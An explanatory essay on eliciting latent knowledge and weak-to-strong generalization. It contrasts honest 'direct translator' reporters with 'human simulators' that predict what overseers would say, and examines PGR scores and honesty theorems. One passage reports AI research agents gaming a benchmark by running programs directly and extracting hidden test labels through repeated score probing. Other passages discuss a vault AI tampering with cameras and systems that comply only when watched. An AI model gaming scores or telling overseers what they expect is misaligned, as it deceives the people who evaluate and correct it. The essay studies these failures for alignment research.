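# Human simulators and direct translators in weak-to-strong generalization

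## What are the two reporters, and what does a weak-to-strong experiment measure?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model learns from the labels of a less capable one and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They studied it at OpenAI as a small version of a problem they expect later, when people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a related problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. A model may work out things that its overseers cannot observe or check, and the problem is how to train it to report this latent knowledge. Their analysis centers on whether a model that people train to answer questions learns to say what it believes or to predict what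 those people would say.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with a story about the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. It is full of sensors, and its machinery can stop even sophisticated robbers. Its owners can watch the room through a camera but do not know how to work the machinery, so they train an AI system to do it. The system's core is a predictor that takes in the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People judge the predicted footage, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage would please them.

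The search may find a plan that fails to protect the diamond but looks as good on screen as one that works, because it leaves a fake on the pedestal or doctors a camera. The owners could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues think that continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is dangerous and unstable.

Once someone has tampered with the camera, the footage no longer depends on what is in the room, so a predictor that still predicts the footage correctly must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. The proposal is to attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owners can reject the plan, even if the footage looks fine and they don't understand how the tampering works.

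### What each reporter computes

To specify what a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, and each variable's possible values have probabilities. They assume that the people who label the training data also use a Bayes net, but with different variables. The labelers' net might contain a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have one variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point.

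The direct translator maps the predictor's variables to the human ones. For the diamond, it searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, then answers according to which human value covers that location.

The human simulator runs the human's own inference on only the first part of the video, the action sequence and the predicted second part of the video. The result is the conclusion a person would reach after watching that footage, and it makes no use of what the predictor has inferred about the room. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as filling in what the human *should* believe and the human simulator as filling in what the human *would* believe.

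Suppose a weak AI runs the vault, and a robber carries the diamond out in full view of the camera. The predictor's variables place the diamond outside the building, so the direct translator answers that it is gone. The human simulator gives the same answer because a person watching the video would. Now suppose a much stronger AI finds a plan in which the robber leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal. The predictor's variables still place the real diamond elsewhere, so the direct translator still answers that it is gone. The human simulator answers that the diamond is still there, because a person watching would think so. It gives this answer however clearly the question is worded and however accurately the predictor models the scene.

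A wrong answer is not enough to identify a human simulator, because the model itself may have been mistaken. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model understood the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model had the latent knowledge to answer correctly. They think the last condition is most likely to hold when a model correctly predicts an event's observable consequences but denies that the event happened. In the fake diamond example, the predictor uses the swap to predict the image, but the reporter still says the diamond is there. Finding this failure in a real system requires some evidence, apart from the answer itself, of what the model had worked out.

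Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are messier than a Bayes net, and use the net as a test case that a good training method should pass. Later work keeps the distinction between the two reporters but not the Bayes net. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. There, a direct translator reports what the model internally represents, and a human simulator reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. A language model has no separate reporter, so "reporter" there means the model's question-answering behaviour.

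In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) clarify that knowledge is latent relative to whoever is asking, and that sharing the data does not always help. A drone's operator may receive the same laser-ranging readings as the drone's AI and be unable to interpret them. They also generalize the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which gives the best guess of whatever mechanism grades its answers, since the grader need not be a person. In a weak-to-strong experiment the grader is a small neural network, but Burns and colleagues still call a student that imitates it a human simulator.

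### The experiment and its score

Burns and colleagues wanted to study how to supervise superhuman models before any existed. In their example, an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code, and human reviewers cannot reliably tell whether the code is safe to run or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. To study this problem with existing models, they used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The procedure has three steps for each task.

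1. Create the weak supervisor. The researchers train a small pretrained model on an answer key (the papers call it "ground truth") and have it label a fresh set of examples. Some of these labels are wrong.
2. Train the strong student. They train a large pretrained model on the small model's labels, errors included.
3. Find the strong ceiling. They train the same large model on correct labels, for comparison.

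They then grade all three models against the answer key on questions held back for testing. The student's score usually falls between the supervisor's and the ceiling, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of that distance it has covered. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models and found gains on 21 language datasets, writes the definition out:

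PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

A better student can have a lower PGR, as a side experiment in Burns and colleagues shows. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a vision model pretrained without class labels. It reached 60.7% after training on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% after training on correct labels, so it recovered 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 58%. With a different DINO model, the student reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. Its gain over AlexNet grew to 7.6 points, but the possible gain grew to 18.3, so the PGR fell to about 42%.

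The main experiments of 2023 used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language-classification datasets, plain training of GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap, according to the paper's summary. The median was closer to a quarter when the smallest supervisor taught the largest student. Adding a confidence loss, which rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions when they conflict with the weak labels, raised that median to nearly 80%. On reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies a human labeller preferred, plain training recovered roughly 10%. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but sometimes exceeded 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size.

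The scores have since gone much higher, at least on small models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent a week tuning existing methods on chat-preference data and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. The student had about four billion parameters and the supervisor half a billion. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was within the noise.

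PGR measures agreement with an answer key, so any process that agrees with the key will score well. Some of those agents showed this when they tried to cheat. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the same project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that on a task of judging whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs and read off the result, without using the teacher or the student. Agents also recovered hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the PGR went up. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

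### A small model in place of the human

The choice of supervisor connects the experiment to the vault. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls humans "weak supervisors" relative to superhuman models and describes the task as eliciting the strong model's latent knowledge. A model able to write complicated code, for example, should already have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor's labels only need to draw out that knowledge. The vault's owners also want their reporter to draw out what a model already knows. Burns and colleagues accordingly offer their procedure as a general way to study the problem of latent knowledge experimentally.

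The human simulator problem also arises in weak-to-strong training, because the second step rewards the student for matching the supervisor, whether or not the supervisor is right. A student that predicted exactly how the small model would label each example would meet this objective perfectly, but it would have exactly the supervisor's accuracy and a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues name the human simulator as an important way for their method to fail, since a superhuman model under naive human supervision might learn to imitate what a person would say instead of giving its own best prediction. EleutherAI points out that the method therefore works only if the student is not too good at its own training objective. Both the paper and the announcement warn that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than a small model's errors are for today's students.

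The analogy is incomplete. Christiano and colleagues can stipulate what the predictor in their story has worked out about the diamond, but the experiment has no direct way to observe what the student believes. The nearest substitute is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues describe as "everything the strong model knows". The ceiling is the proportion of questions the large model gets right after training on correct labels. It does not measure what the student believed about any particular question when it answered. The other two numbers in the formula are also accuracies and have the same limitation.

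### Honesty and truthfulness

Burns and colleagues describe this distinction using standard terms from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021). A system is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it believes what it says. If someone swaps the diamond in the vault so cleverly that even the predictor is fooled, the direct translator will report that the diamond is safe, which is honest but false. When the diamond is in its place, the human simulator gives the same report, which is true even though the simulator produced it by predicting what a viewer would think. *Truthful AI* recommends truthfulness as the standard for AI systems partly because it is easier to check than honesty. One can compare a statement with the world without settling what it means for a machine to believe something.

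*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures an AI model's honesty by comparing its statements with its beliefs, and separately measures its accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the answer key. A weak-to-strong experiment compares the student's statements directly with the answer key, so it measures truthfulness rather than honesty or accuracy in MASK's sense.

Friedl and colleagues define truthfulness and honesty exactly. Suppose a question asks for the value of a variable Y. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if the system's own model of the world, given what the system has observed, assigns y at least as high a probability as any other value. A single answer from a human simulator can easily be honest, since the human's best guess and the system's own best guess will often be the same. But a system is honest under their definition only if it always gives honest answers, in unfamiliar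 situations as well as familiar ones, and a human simulator does not meet this requirement.

Honesty and truthfulness coincide under some conditions. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, a system with enough information and capability will always guess correctly, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Conversely, Evans and colleagues remark that a *fully* truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. A high PGR does not provide that guarantee, because the students in these experiments are far from fully truthful. The student that learned from AlexNet rose from 56.6% to 60.7%, and even its ceiling left more than a third of the images wrong. An honest model with many mistaken beliefs could produce such a score, and so, it seems, could a model whose answers don't depend on its beliefs. Even flawless labels would not distinguish the two reporters, since both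 can fit them equally well.

When a strong student is more accurate than the supervisor it learned from, does the gain show that the student reports what it believes? Or could a student that only predicts what an overseer would say have made the same gain?

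## Why can training on correct answers produce either reporter?

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how much the model's answers differ from the labels. In ordinary supervised training, the loss depends only on the answers, so two reporters that give the same answers to every training question have the same loss, however they arrive at those answers.

Christiano and colleagues show a problem with the obvious way to train a reporter for the SmartVault. People label only situations they fully understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is blatant. They hope a reporter trained on these easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly. On the easy questions, however, a person who watched the video would be right about what happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator both answer every question correctly and have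 equal losses. They give different answers only where a person watching would be wrong, and the training set contains no such cases because people could not label them reliably.

Which reporter the model learns therefore depends on the training method's inductive bias, not just on the loss. Inductive bias is the method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others when all of them fit the data. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which reporter this bias favours. They want an argument that training will not find the human simulator, but do not have one.

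### Errors in the labels

Mistakes in the labels make training favour the human simulator. If the labellers miss some tampering and write that the diamond is safe, a direct translator that correctly reports the tampering incurs a loss, while the human simulator gives the same wrong answer as the labellers and incurs none.

Yudkowsky (2016) had described this problem five years earlier in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. One person places objects in front of an AI system's webcam, and a second person presses a button on seeing a strawberry on the pedestal. The button presses are the labels. One day the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf. A model of what strawberries are can't explain that label, but a model of what causes button presses can, by taking account of the peel on the floor. The second model also predicts the correct labels, since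 strawberries are among the things that cause button presses. The most accurate predictor of the labels is therefore a model of the person and the button, provided the system understands enough about both. A system that had learned the concept of "whatever causes a button press" would count a realistic plastic strawberry as a success, or a small robot that ran over and pressed the button.

Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the argument with a single wrong label. One false answer in the training list breaks the rule "tell the truth" but still fits "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth", so a learner that must fit the list perfectly would learn the second rule. A few mistakes need not outweigh a strong inductive bias towards honest answers. But Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021) argues that if people keep collecting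 data, sometimes err, and do nothing clever to fix or ignore the errors, training will converge on a model that predicts the labelling process, however good the inductive bias.

In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues write that the labels must in one sense contain no systematic error at all, because the human simulator can copy any such error and achieve a lower loss. They still regard errors as the lesser problem, since a method with no bias towards the direct translator may learn the human simulator even from perfect labels. A method that favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect will also learn it when they are very slightly imperfect. How much error it can tolerate depends on how much data it needs. If 10,000 examples were enough to learn the direct translator, any error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable.

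The appendix lists several ways to stay within the margin. One is to stop penalizing answers just for differing from the human's. Developers would generate an alternative to each answer and assign a loss of 1 only if a person judged the answer unambiguously worse. This protects an honest reporter from arbitrary differences in human answers, but it also lets many poor answers through. For example, if the diamond stays in the room, an answer that gave this a 10% chance is not unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%. Christiano and colleagues think developers could avoid this problem by drawing many samples from the model to estimate its probabilities.

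Another suggestion is to train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, so that people abstain when unsure. According to the appendix, one error in a billion is not an extraordinary standard with such help. If a few bad labels would still tip the model towards the human simulator, those labels must strongly influence its answers to questions on which the two reporters disagree. Developers could look for examples with that influence and relabel or discard them. They could also use a learner that needs less data, although some ways of speeding up learning make the human simulator more likely. For example, a reporter that shares parameters with the predictor may learn faster, but it may also more easily reuse the predictor's knowledge of how people think.

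### Better labels

Once the errors are removed, the direct translator and the human simulator again fit the training data equally well. To favour the direct translator, the training set must include questions that people watching the video would get wrong but that somebody can label correctly. Christiano and colleagues consider increasingly ambitious ways to obtain such labels. They treat the research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a consistent scenario in which that strategy produces a bad reporter. One such scenario defeats the strategy, however unlikely it is.

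The builder first has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the results. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer checks for three different ones, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. The operator labels the example as tampering, so a reporter that simulates the observer now gets the question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

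The breaker responds with a better simulator, a reporter that reasons with human concepts but more thoroughly than any person. The observer failed only because they lacked the right idea, and could have followed the plan if the operator had explained it. The new reporter checks for all hundred vulnerabilities, so it would find number 9. It might miss a cleverer attack, but Christiano and colleagues argue that this would happen only when the predictor had missed the attack too, and then the direct translator would also answer wrongly. If so, no training example favours the direct translator. The two reporters give different answers later, when a superhuman AI exploits something that human concepts leave out, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look innocuous.

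The builder next proposes expanding the set of human concepts. AI assistants could help people propose hypotheses, run experiments and learn the relevant physics, and an operator with this knowledge could stage and label attacks that no unaided person could understand. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and do their best, but object that this approach may require too much computation. The predictor gained its knowledge through gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters until its predictions are good. Science in a form people can follow may not reach the same knowledge with a similar amount of computation. A future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might take much less computation to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

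Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the AI. On that budget, people may still understand less than the predictor. If so, a reporter that makes the best inferences it can with the best concepts people could afford to acquire will fit every label, but it will fail to report tampering that relies on knowledge beyond those concepts.

In the last proposal, called imitative generalization, people use machine learning to search for the changes to their picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and then adopt those changes. This might close the gap between what science finds and what gradient descent finds. But the picture that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still not know how to label whether the diamond was safe. Christiano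 and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They conclude that better data will not be enough in the worst case, and they turn to penalizing features of the reporter other than its answers, such as its complexity.

These thought experiments describe what could go wrong but don't estimate how often it would. The builder also makes some progress at every stage. A reporter that fails only on attacks beyond the best science that is practical to do is much safer than one that fails whenever an observer lacks the right idea. Better labels rule out the cruder simulators and postpone the failure, but at every stage the direct translator is still not the only reporter that fits them.

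### A theorem about perfect feedback

Friedl and colleagues turn the informal argument into a theorem. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs that represent a situation and the decisions an agent makes in it. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for the agent's decisions, and diamonds for utility, the quantity that training rewards. An arrow from one circle to another means that the first fact influences the second. An arrow into a square means that the agent has that information when it decides.

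Their running example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question and a report with three measurements: temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its decision is the answer it gives. The report does not cover sunshine, but sunshine affects the measurements, so the system can make an informed guess about it. The variables with arrows into the decision are *observable* for the system, and all the others are *latent*. The developers see only the same reports, so sunshine is latent for them too. They can check an answer about temperature against the report, but not an answer about sunshine. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

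Training covers only some conditions. The system might be trained on reports from a place where the temperature averages 10°C and later receive reports from a country where it averages 20°C. Friedl and colleagues call each set of conditions a distribution. They define a policy as a way of choosing answers given a report and a question, and an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every distribution. An agent is *robustly capable* if the policy it assigns to each distribution has the highest expected utility there. Suppose the system learns that the wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". If its reward depends on the real wind, which the developers check at another station, a robustly capable agent stops repeating the report and estimates the wind from the other measurements or from how windy the place usually is.

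Friedl and colleagues represent fallible feedback by adding to the diagram an evaluator, which makes its best guess at the right answer from what it can observe. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's and 0 otherwise.

The first proof is a version of the label-error argument. It shows that if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The agent then gets the most reward by giving the likely verdict, and a robustly capable agent always does what gets the most reward. It also has an accurate model of the world, so it does not believe the answer it gives. Random slips are not learnable. If an evaluator ticks the wrong box at random once in fifty times, its most likely verdict is still the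 true one, so the honest answer still gets the most reward.

The main theorem concerns feedback without mistakes. Friedl and colleagues introduce it with the example of a football referee who relies on his linesmen. After the match, an infallible video review checks every decision he made. The referee earns most by calling what he believes, even though the linesmen sometimes mislead him, so correct feedback rewards honesty. But a referee who tried to guess the review's verdict would make the same calls. Their calls would differ only at a match where the review was unreliable.

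The theorem has four conditions:

- Training rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions.
- It does make mistakes on some other distribution.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions. This means that, for all the developers know, it might output any of them.

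Under these conditions, training may output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is always right on the training distributions, so the same policies are optimal for both goals there. Training might therefore output an agent that aims to agree with the evaluator and does so perfectly on every distribution, because its policies in training are also optimal for telling the truth. On the distribution where the evaluator errs, the evaluator's likely answer to at least one question differs from the likely truth, and this agent gives the evaluator's answer.

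Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a system that judges whether computer code is correct, trained on labels that an engineer supplies without error. The system may have learned to judge correctness or to predict the engineer's labels, and nothing in training distinguishes the two. The two methods give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

### How much the theorem rules out

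Friedl and colleagues state in their abstract that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty, even if the feedback is perfect. Their theorem is narrower, because it covers only strategies that are indifferent in the sense above. That condition already assumes much of the conclusion. If training might output any agent that does perfectly in training, the proof only has to show that an evaluation simulator is one of them. A method with a known bias towards honest agents would not be indifferent, so the theorem would not apply to it. A method might also produce honest agents every time without its developers being able to establish this.

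The theorem also doesn't give the probability of either outcome. An honest agent satisfies the same conditions, so training may produce one instead. The chance of a simulator depends on the inductive bias and could be 99% or one in a million. Alexander writes that with flawless labels the AI will choose for "inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin", but the argument doesn't imply even odds. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. Their result therefore shows that training can fail to distinguish the two reporters even when translation isn't difficult. But the assumption also excludes the kind of case that Christiano and colleagues consider hardest, in which the model's concepts are difficult to express in human ones.

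*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar result for tests instead of training. Suppose a model can detect signs that someone is evaluating it, and two hypotheses about its alignment imply the same behaviour in every situation the evaluator examines. No test confined to those situations can then establish which hypothesis is true. The paper presents this as a limit under stated assumptions, not a universal impossibility, and the theorem about honest agents can fairly be described the same way.

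When training data fit several rules, the usual remedy is to collect more varied data. *Norms at a Price* (2026) describes a system for which this cannot work, one that complies with its norms only when someone is observing it. Nobody can obtain the data that would distinguish this system from a fully compliant one, because scoring an action requires observing it. The problem is somewhat less severe with human simulators, because developers can sometimes label a question that an overseer would get wrong, as the vault's operator does. But they cannot label questions on which the AI knows better than everyone available, and those are the questions for which they most need an honest reporter.

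### Is honest answering the natural thing to learn?

Equal loss alone is a weak reason to worry about a particular reporter, because countless absurd reporters also fit the training data. One of them answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it answers "banana". Christiano and colleagues dismiss this reporter in a footnote because they expect realistic regularization to exclude it. Regularization means techniques, such as stopping training early, that discourage needlessly complicated solutions. The human simulator is therefore a serious alternative to the direct translator only if training could find it about as easily.

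Optimists expect the direct translator to have the advantage. The predictor must already work out what is happening to make its predictions, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that understanding into words. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports the impression, from seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, that a large fraction of the optimists among them expect to find some strategy that gets sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly. This is evidence that the view is common, but little evidence that it is right.

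Christiano replies that predicting people may be just as natural, especially for a system whose work already requires it. His example is an AI that makes money for its owner and buys a stock because it has inferred that executives are discussing a merger. Such a system already has a model of people and could reuse it to predict how a person would answer a question. To report its own beliefs, it might first have to learn to translate them into language.

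In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano illustrates this comparison with made-up numbers. Suppose both kinds of model share a picture of the world that takes a trillion bits to specify. Reading off the predicted human answer might take another 1,000 bits, while translation might take another 10,000 because it has to encode what words mean. Training that favors short descriptions would then produce the simulator. With a different model or set of questions, translation could take fewer bits.

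A reader's summary in the comments on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* adds a possibility between the two reporters. A system might translate its beliefs into human concepts or observations and then deduce its answer from those alone. It would lose whatever the human concepts could not express. The summary's example is a robot hand that only looked as if it was grasping an object.

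Developers might also change which reporter is natural to learn. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design in which the training data record that a given author wrote a given claim. The system must treat the claim's truth as one of the unobserved variables that could explain why the author wrote it. A single fact can then account for what many sources wrote, and under the paper's assumptions this favours explaining the facts over imitating the writers. If those assumptions hold in a real system, training no longer favours both reporters equally and the impossibility theorem does not apply, but the theorem offers no way to check whether they hold.

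### Training on weak labels

Weak-to-strong experiments never have the flawless labels that produce an exact tie. AlexNet mislabels more than 40% of images, thousands of times the error rate of one in 10,000 used as an example in the appendix on data errors. Its mistakes are also learnable in Friedl and colleagues' sense, because a weak supervisor is a fixed neural network that receives the same question as the student. A student with a perfect model of that network could predict every mistake it makes. Their result on learnable mistakes implies that a robustly capable student would always give the supervisor's answer and recover none of the performance gap.

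Actual students often recover a good part of it, so they are not robustly capable in this sense. Either the supervisor's mistakes are hard for them to predict, or training stopped before they learned to predict them. The result on learnable mistakes describes the student that perfect optimization would produce, and a more capable student or a longer training run might come closer to it.

Errors in the labels favour a simulator of the weak supervisor, because it reproduces them, but not a simulator of a better judge. The second kind of simulator predicts what someone more competent than the supervisor, such as a careful annotator, would answer. Wherever that judge's answer matches the model's own belief, this simulator and the direct translator give the same answer, so they have the same loss even if the label is wrong. If the judge's answers match the model's beliefs on every training question,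 the two reporters have equal losses over the whole training set, however many labels are wrong.

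## What does a gain over the weak supervisor rule out?

A student that simulated its weak supervisor exactly would have a PGR of 0, so a positive PGR rules that out. It does not rule out a direct translator or a simulator of a better judge, such as the careful annotators who wrote the answer key. Both can beat the supervisor, and they score the same wherever the better judge's answer would match what the model believes.

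When a question has two possible answers, a student that disagrees with its supervisor gains a point relative to the supervisor if the supervisor was wrong and loses one if the supervisor was right. Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and its student answers 845 correctly. The student must have corrected at least 145 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes. A student that copied the supervisor but gave the other answer on a random tenth of the questions would correct about 30 mistakes but get about 70 of the supervisor's right answers wrong, for a score of about 660. A gain therefore means that the student disagrees with its supervisor mainly where the supervisor is wrong. The student may still copy many of the supervisor's other mistakes, as students in these experiments do.

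The weak labels contain no examples of a better judge, so a student can simulate one only if it learned about such judges earlier. Language models could have done so in pretraining, where they learn to predict text by many people, including some who know their subject. In an essay also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2025) describes how this could produce a gain over the supervisor. On his account, the strong model is already better than its supervisor at predicting how a competent person would answer. Training on the weak labels tunes it to act like the closest match in its pretraining data, which is a competent person. Demski infers that human-level performance may be the most the method can reach. To go further, a student would need some other source of good answers, such as the inductive bias of its architecture.

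Demski offers this explanation informally and does not test it. It also fits a student that learned the subject from competent people and now reports what it believes. But it makes the simulator of a better judge a serious possibility for language models, since pretraining already teaches everything such a simulator needs.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose human annotators wrote the answer key for a test of 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The key is wrong on 40 questions, and the strong model computes the right answer to all 40. The weak supervisor matches the key on 700 questions. The strong ceiling, which is the same strong model trained on the annotators' labels, matches it on 920, so the gap is 220 questions.

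A direct translator gives the true answer to the 40 questions where the answer key is wrong, so it loses a point on each. It matches the key on 845 of the other 960 questions, and the model is mistaken about the remaining 115. The translator's PGR is (845 − 700) / 220, or 0.66.

A simulator of the annotators matches the key on the same 845 questions. It misses the same 115 because it predicts that a careful annotator would give the model's own answer, which is wrong. On 35 of the 40 questions with a wrong key, it gains a point by predicting the annotators' mistake. Its total is 880, so its PGR is (880 − 700) / 220, or 0.82.

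| | Direct translator | Simulator of the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Matches where the key is right (960 questions) | 845 | 845 |
| Matches where the key is wrong (40 questions) | 0 | 35 |
| Total matches | 845 | 880 |
| PGR | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| True answers | 885 | 850 |

The simulator scores higher even though it gives 35 fewer true answers. A researcher who used PGR to choose between two training methods would pick the one that produced the simulator.

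The simulator's lead is the number of key errors it predicts divided by the gap, which here is 35 / 220, or 0.16. The same 35 questions would produce a larger lead if the gap were narrower. In the smaller of the two AlexNet experiments, the gap was 7.1 points, or 71 questions in 1,000, so the lead would be 35 / 71, or 0.49.

The lead depends on the annotators' errors being predictable and on the model having the correct answer where they are wrong. If the errors were random, the simulator would predict the true answer and miss those 40 points, as the translator does. If the model had the same misconceptions as the annotators, both students would repeat the errors and gain the points.

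Now suppose someone corrects the 40 errors in the key, and the scores of the supervisor and the ceiling happen to stay the same. The translator matches the corrected key on 885 questions, for a PGR of 0.84, and the simulator matches it on 850, for a PGR of 0.68. The students' ranking has reversed, although their answers are the same as before.

### Where the answer key comes from

The answer key in Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling task records the labellers' preferences, so a student that predicted the labellers perfectly would score 100%. A direct translator that reported which reply the model considers better would be marked wrong whenever a confident mistake in a reply fooled the labeller. The strong ceiling is biased the same way, because it comes from training the strong model on the labellers' choices. A PGR of 1 on this task, which the 2023 students were far from reaching, would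 mean that the student predicts labellers as well as a model trained on their choices.

Keys of this kind contain errors that a knowledgeable model could notice. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists several from the first version of RewardBench, a popular test of reward models. For part of the chat section, RewardBench's makers paired models with very different win rates on another test and marked the more successful model's reply as better. People checked the rankings by hand, but had no independent standard for the content. One prompt called for a first-person account of reaching the summit of Everest, and the reply marked as better opens by explaining that an AI has no emotions. In another pair, the reply marked as better confidently invents two classes of pigment. A model that chose the other reply because it knew the pigments did not exist would lose a point.

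The judge behind a key can be a model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-4 decided the correct answer for some of RewardBench's harder chat prompts, and suggests that this favours reward models that learned from GPT-4's preferences. Such models gain by predicting the judge that wrote the key, as the simulator does in the invented example.

The 22 language datasets in Burns and colleagues' main experiments have different kinds of answer keys. SciQ's science questions have factual answers, but one of the ethics datasets asks whether an excuse is valid and another dataset asks whether a tweet is positive or negative, so their keys record a person's judgment. The headline PGR is a median over all 22 datasets, and the paper's plots replace the dataset names with numbers in a random order, so a reader cannot check whether students recovered more of the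 gap on questions of fact.

Chess puzzles have an objectively best move. The puzzles come from the website Lichess, each with a sequence of optimal moves, and the model has to find the first. A student that predicted the moves of strong human players would be marked wrong wherever those players tend to make mistakes, so the answer key doesn't favor a human simulator. But on puzzles that strong players solve, the simulator and a direct translator would choose the same move, so the score can't distinguish them.

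In an appendix, Burns and colleagues come close to comparing a human simulator with a weak-to-strong student. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only by players rated at least 1800, roughly the level of a good club player. Those players did not always choose the best move, so when the pretrained model continues a game without further training, it is doing something close to predicting a good human player. Students with much weaker supervisors sometimes solved fewer chess puzzles than this untuned model of the same size. The comparison is imperfect, because a model may predict good players partly by working out good moves. Still, it shows that a language model can score respectably on puzzles with objectively correct answers while continuing human games.

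### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues raise a related worry about their results, which they call pretraining leakage. Their models learned from text that people wrote, so the pretraining data already contained examples of human-level performance on many of the tasks. They think it highly likely, for example, that science questions like those in SciQ appeared in GPT-4's pretraining data in some form. The weak labels may therefore only have drawn out behavior that was common in that data. A superhuman model might instead learn its most important knowledge from raw data or by trial and error, without human examples, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out. In that case, the experiments would make weak-to-strong training look easier than it will be.

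Some of their other results are consistent with this. On seven sampled language tasks, the largest models often did about as well with five solved examples in a prompt as after training on correct labels. Burns and colleagues conclude that it is fairly easy to elicit what these models know about such tasks. They also conjecture that leakage helps prompting even more than it helps training, since a prompt works best on a task the model expects to encounter. In reward modelling, the PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points when they first trained the student on the dialogues and replies without the preferences. They acknowledge that some of those replies may have come from people or stronger models, which would be another leak.

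Leakage matters for the choice between the two reporters because it gives a model what it needs to simulate a better judge. A model that has read thousands of answers by competent people has learned some of the facts in those answers and also how competent people answer.

The experiment with AlexNet and DINO removes this source of help, because DINO learned from images without any category labels. AlexNet labelled 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into categories. Burns and colleagues trained two students on 40,000 of these images and kept 10,000 for testing. Each student was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the frozen DINO model's internal representation of an image as input. The more accurate student still recovered about 42% of the gap.

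DINO's training data had no examples of annotators at work, so it is hard to see how it could have simulated one. More likely, DINO had already grouped similar images together, and AlexNet's labels were accurate enough to attach the right name to most groups. This is the paper's best evidence that a student can outperform its supervisor by using structure it had already learned. It is less informative about language models, which were trained on a great deal of human judgment and might use it. DINO also had no names for its groups until the probe learned them from AlexNet, so it hardly had a belief about "scarves" for a direct translator to report.

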